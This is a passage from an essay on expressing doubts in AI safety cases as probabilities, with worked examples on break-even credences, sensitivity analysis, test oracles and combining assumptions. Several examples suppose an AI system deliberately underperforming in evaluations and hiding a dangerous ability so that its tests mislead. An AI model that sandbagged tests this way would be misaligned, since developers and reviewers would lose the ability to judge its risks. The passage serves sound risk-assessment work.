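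0.79 × 0.1% + 0.21 × 10% ≈ 2.2%,

more than twice the tolerable limit. The factor of five is also a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. Any factor above 1.9 would take the credence below the break-even point.

Someone with a credence of 100% could not respond to the reports, since Bayes' theorem cannot lower a probability of 1. But people who accept an assumption can still respond to evidence against it. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would record the reports as a defeater, and the claim would count as unsupported until somebody dealt with it. This is sensible and cautious, and it needs no number. But every credible doubt makes a claim count as unsupported, so the reviewer needs some other way to decide whether to withdraw the system today or investigate for a month while people continue to use it.

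A range can be enough here. If the reviewers had recorded a credence between 92% and 98%, the reports would reduce it to between 70% and 90.7%, entirely below the break-even credence of 90.9%.

A recorded answer to the break-even question works less well. "At least 91%" could mean 92%, which the reports would lower to about 70%, or 99.9%, which they would lower only to 99.5%. The reviewers could ask whether their earlier credence was above about 98%, the level needed for it to stay above 91% after the reports. But they would have to remember how sure they had been when they had already seen evidence that they were wrong. It would be better to record how far above the threshold their credence was when they first answered the break-even question.

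### Choosing what to test next

A probability can also help a developer rank doubts for investigation, as Barrett and colleagues proposed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that testers used weak tools, which would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. There is a 3% chance that the system deliberately underperformed, which would add 20 points. The expected additions are

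0.10 × 2 = 0.2 points and 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points.

If investigating either doubt takes the same effort and is equally likely to settle it, the developer should start with deliberate underperformance.

Labels would not clearly show which doubt matters more, because weak tools would be "moderately likely with a minor effect" and deliberate underperformance would be "unlikely with a major effect". The developer can compare them without exact figures. Deliberate underperformance would add ten times as much risk, so the developer only has to ask whether it is at least a tenth as likely as weak tools.

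The most important doubt may be one that no available test can settle. If the developer has no good way to detect deliberate underperformance, testing with better tools might reduce the risk more than the same effort put into trying to detect it. The probability assigned to each doubt doesn't measure how much further testing would reduce the risk.

Engineers use sensitivity analysis for the same purpose, varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna give an example in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025), where a formal proof and test results support a claim about an algorithm. They are 50% confident that the proof is correct, in which case it fully supports the claim. They are 90% confident in the test results, but these give the claim only 17% support, because no practical number of tests could cover every case.

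If the two kinds of evidence are independent and nothing else supports the claim, confidence in it is

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) ≈ 58%.

Raising confidence in the proof by ten percentage points would add about 8.5 points to this figure, compared with less than one point for the same increase in confidence in the test results. The engineers should therefore have an expert check the proof, and the same would apply if their confidence in it were 40% or 60%.

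Hobbs and colleagues also looked for doubts that affect several parts of a case at once. They had heard of a safety case whose authors discovered after issuing it that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that used the equipment, but the diagram of the argument didn't show which tests those were.

To find such weaknesses earlier, they added details such as the author, approver and approval time to the 42 pieces of evidence in an example safety case for a train control system. Their program detected that one person had approved a 29-page report in less than three hours, and lowered confidence in everything else she had approved. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68% because she had approved almost all of the verification reports.

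An AI developer could do the same with a team that chose the tools for every test. If doubt about the team's methods would greatly reduce confidence in the top claim, the developer has a good reason to ask another team to repeat some of the work, even if it doesn't believe the original team did badly.

Hobbs and colleagues treat their confidence figures as starting points to vary and compare, not as accurate values. They warn that software can turn several rough estimates into a figure such as 73.3662625% when "about 75%" would be more honest. By that standard, they could have reported their own 67.68% as "about two-thirds".

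### A test oracle that engineers merely assumed was correct

Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network to examine the assumption that the test oracle, which judges whether each software test has passed, is correct. Their assurance argument offers no evidence for this assumption. In the network, the software and the oracle both come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both faulty.

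If the oracle is correct, a faulty system passes its tests 5% of the time. An engineer who accepted the oracle's correctness as certain would use this figure. When the network includes doubt about the oracle, the figure rises to 33.07%.

The large difference comes from the shared specification. With Bloomfield and Rushby's inputs, the oracle is faulty only about 3% of the time overall, but about 35% of the time when the software is faulty. Someone who used the overall 3% for faulty software would calculate that a faulty system passes only about 8% of the time. The evaluation-to-deployment assumption could have the same problem, because a system that hides a dangerous ability also makes its tests misleading. A developer could be right that the assumption holds for most systems even if it often fails for the dangerous ones.

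An oracle is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby tried adding a requirement that the specification be testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it correctly captures what the system should do. With this requirement, the chance that a faulty system passes fell from 33.07% to 13.33%, and the chance that a correct system passes rose slightly, from 98.53% to 99.45%. However, about 6% of specifications in the network would fail the requirement and need more work.

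Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example. Their published results don't match one of the printed inputs. The printed table gives a faulty system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is faulty too. With that input, the requirement would reduce the chance of accepting a faulty system from 13.7% to 7.6%. The input would have to be about 86% to produce the published results.

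The discrepancy helps to show why a what-if test can be useful without true inputs. The requirement reduces the chance of accepting a faulty system by about 60% with one input and about 45% with the other. With the other inputs unchanged, the requirement helps whenever a faulty oracle passes more faulty systems than a correct one does. An engineer can be confident that a faulty oracle does this without knowing either probability. That is a reason to make specifications testable, but it doesn't justify telling a regulator that 13.33% of faulty systems will pass.

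Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think the relationships between the values often matter more than the values themselves. People who build such a network have to consider how one mistake could cause another. But a what-if test can explore only the connections they included. Someone who forgot that the software and the oracle share a specification could vary every probability in the network and never discover the problem.

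An AI developer can vary two inputs to run a what-if test on the assumption that evaluation results carry over to deployment. The table again sets the yearly risk at 0.1% for the case where the assumption holds.

| Credence in the assumption | Total risk if failure carries 2% | Total risk if failure carries 10% | Total risk if failure carries 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
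| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If everyone agrees that the risk would be at most 2% if the link failed, they can stop arguing about whether their credence in the link should be 80% or 99%, because the total risk is below 1% either way. But if some reviewers think the risk could be 50% if the link failed, even 95% credence is too low to keep the total below 1%.

### Several assumptions at once

Small doubts can add up to a large one, so a developer who accepts ten assumptions separately may miss the combined risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 10% if any of the ten is false and 0.1% otherwise. The total yearly risk then stays within 1% only if the probability that at least one assumption is false is no more than about 9.1%.

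Reviewers can add up doubts expressed as numerical ranges, but not labels such as "minor". Even then, the total range may be too wide to support a decision. For example, ten doubts of between 0.5% and 2% each add up to between 5% and 20%.

The developer could instead divide the permitted doubt equally and ask reviewers whether each of the ten assumptions is at least 99.1% likely. If they can say yes to all ten, the total risk is within the limit however the assumptions are related. But if they are only 97% sure of one assumption, they need to know how far above 99.1% the other nine are. Adding doubts therefore requires an upper limit on each doubt, though not an exact credence.

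### Keeping score afterwards

Suppose reviewers accept 50 assumptions over several years, and six turn out to be false. If the reviewers meant that each assumption was at least 99% likely to be true, they should have expected at most 0.5 false assumptions on average, so their judgement was poor. If they meant at least 85%, they should have expected up to 7.5, so six would be reasonable. If the assumptions were recorded only as "accepted", nobody can tell which the reviewers meant.

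Break-even answers are easier to check. If the reviewers said that each of the 50 assumptions was at least 91% likely, they should expect no more than about 4.5 to be false. Six would be slightly more than expected but could easily be bad luck. Such a record can show that reviewers are overconfident, but they would need to record ranges or exact credences to show whether they can tell a 92% assumption from a 99% one.

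Labels can also acquire a meaning over time. If 4% of the doubts that reviewers called "negligible" turned out to be justified, later readers would know roughly what the word meant. But this takes many cases and consistent use of the word, and it doesn't help the people who make the early decisions.

### The doubt behind the number

A developer who writes only "95%" can also lose information. Suppose two developers each have this credence in the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. One is worried that testers used weak tools, and the other that the system deliberately underperformed. Both repeat the tests with better tools, and the systems fail again. The first developer should become much more confident, but the second should hardly change their mind, because a system that underperformed before could do so again. A reviewer therefore has to know the reason for the doubt to work out how much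 the new result matters.

Ord and colleagues describe a disaster caused by a model that was too narrow. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout contaminated part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the general physics but had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which produced most of the energy. If they had written "we assume that lithium-7 contributes nothing", another physicist might have challenged it, whereas a statement that they were 95% confident in their estimate would have given a critic little to investigate.

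A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Dempster-Shafer theory represents this as uncommitted belief, but a developer can also explain it in terms of the decision. Suppose two reviewers both give a probability of 95%. The first bases it on a long record of similar systems, and another week of work would move it by no more than one point. The second is guessing, and another week of work would probably raise the figure to 99% but has about a 21% chance of lowering it to 80%.

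Both reviewers would approve the release today, because 95% is above the break-even credence of 91%. But the second reviewer has a much better reason to wait, because there is about a one in five chance that a week of work would reverse the decision. The developer should therefore record what further investigation could reveal, and whether it could bring the credence below 91%.
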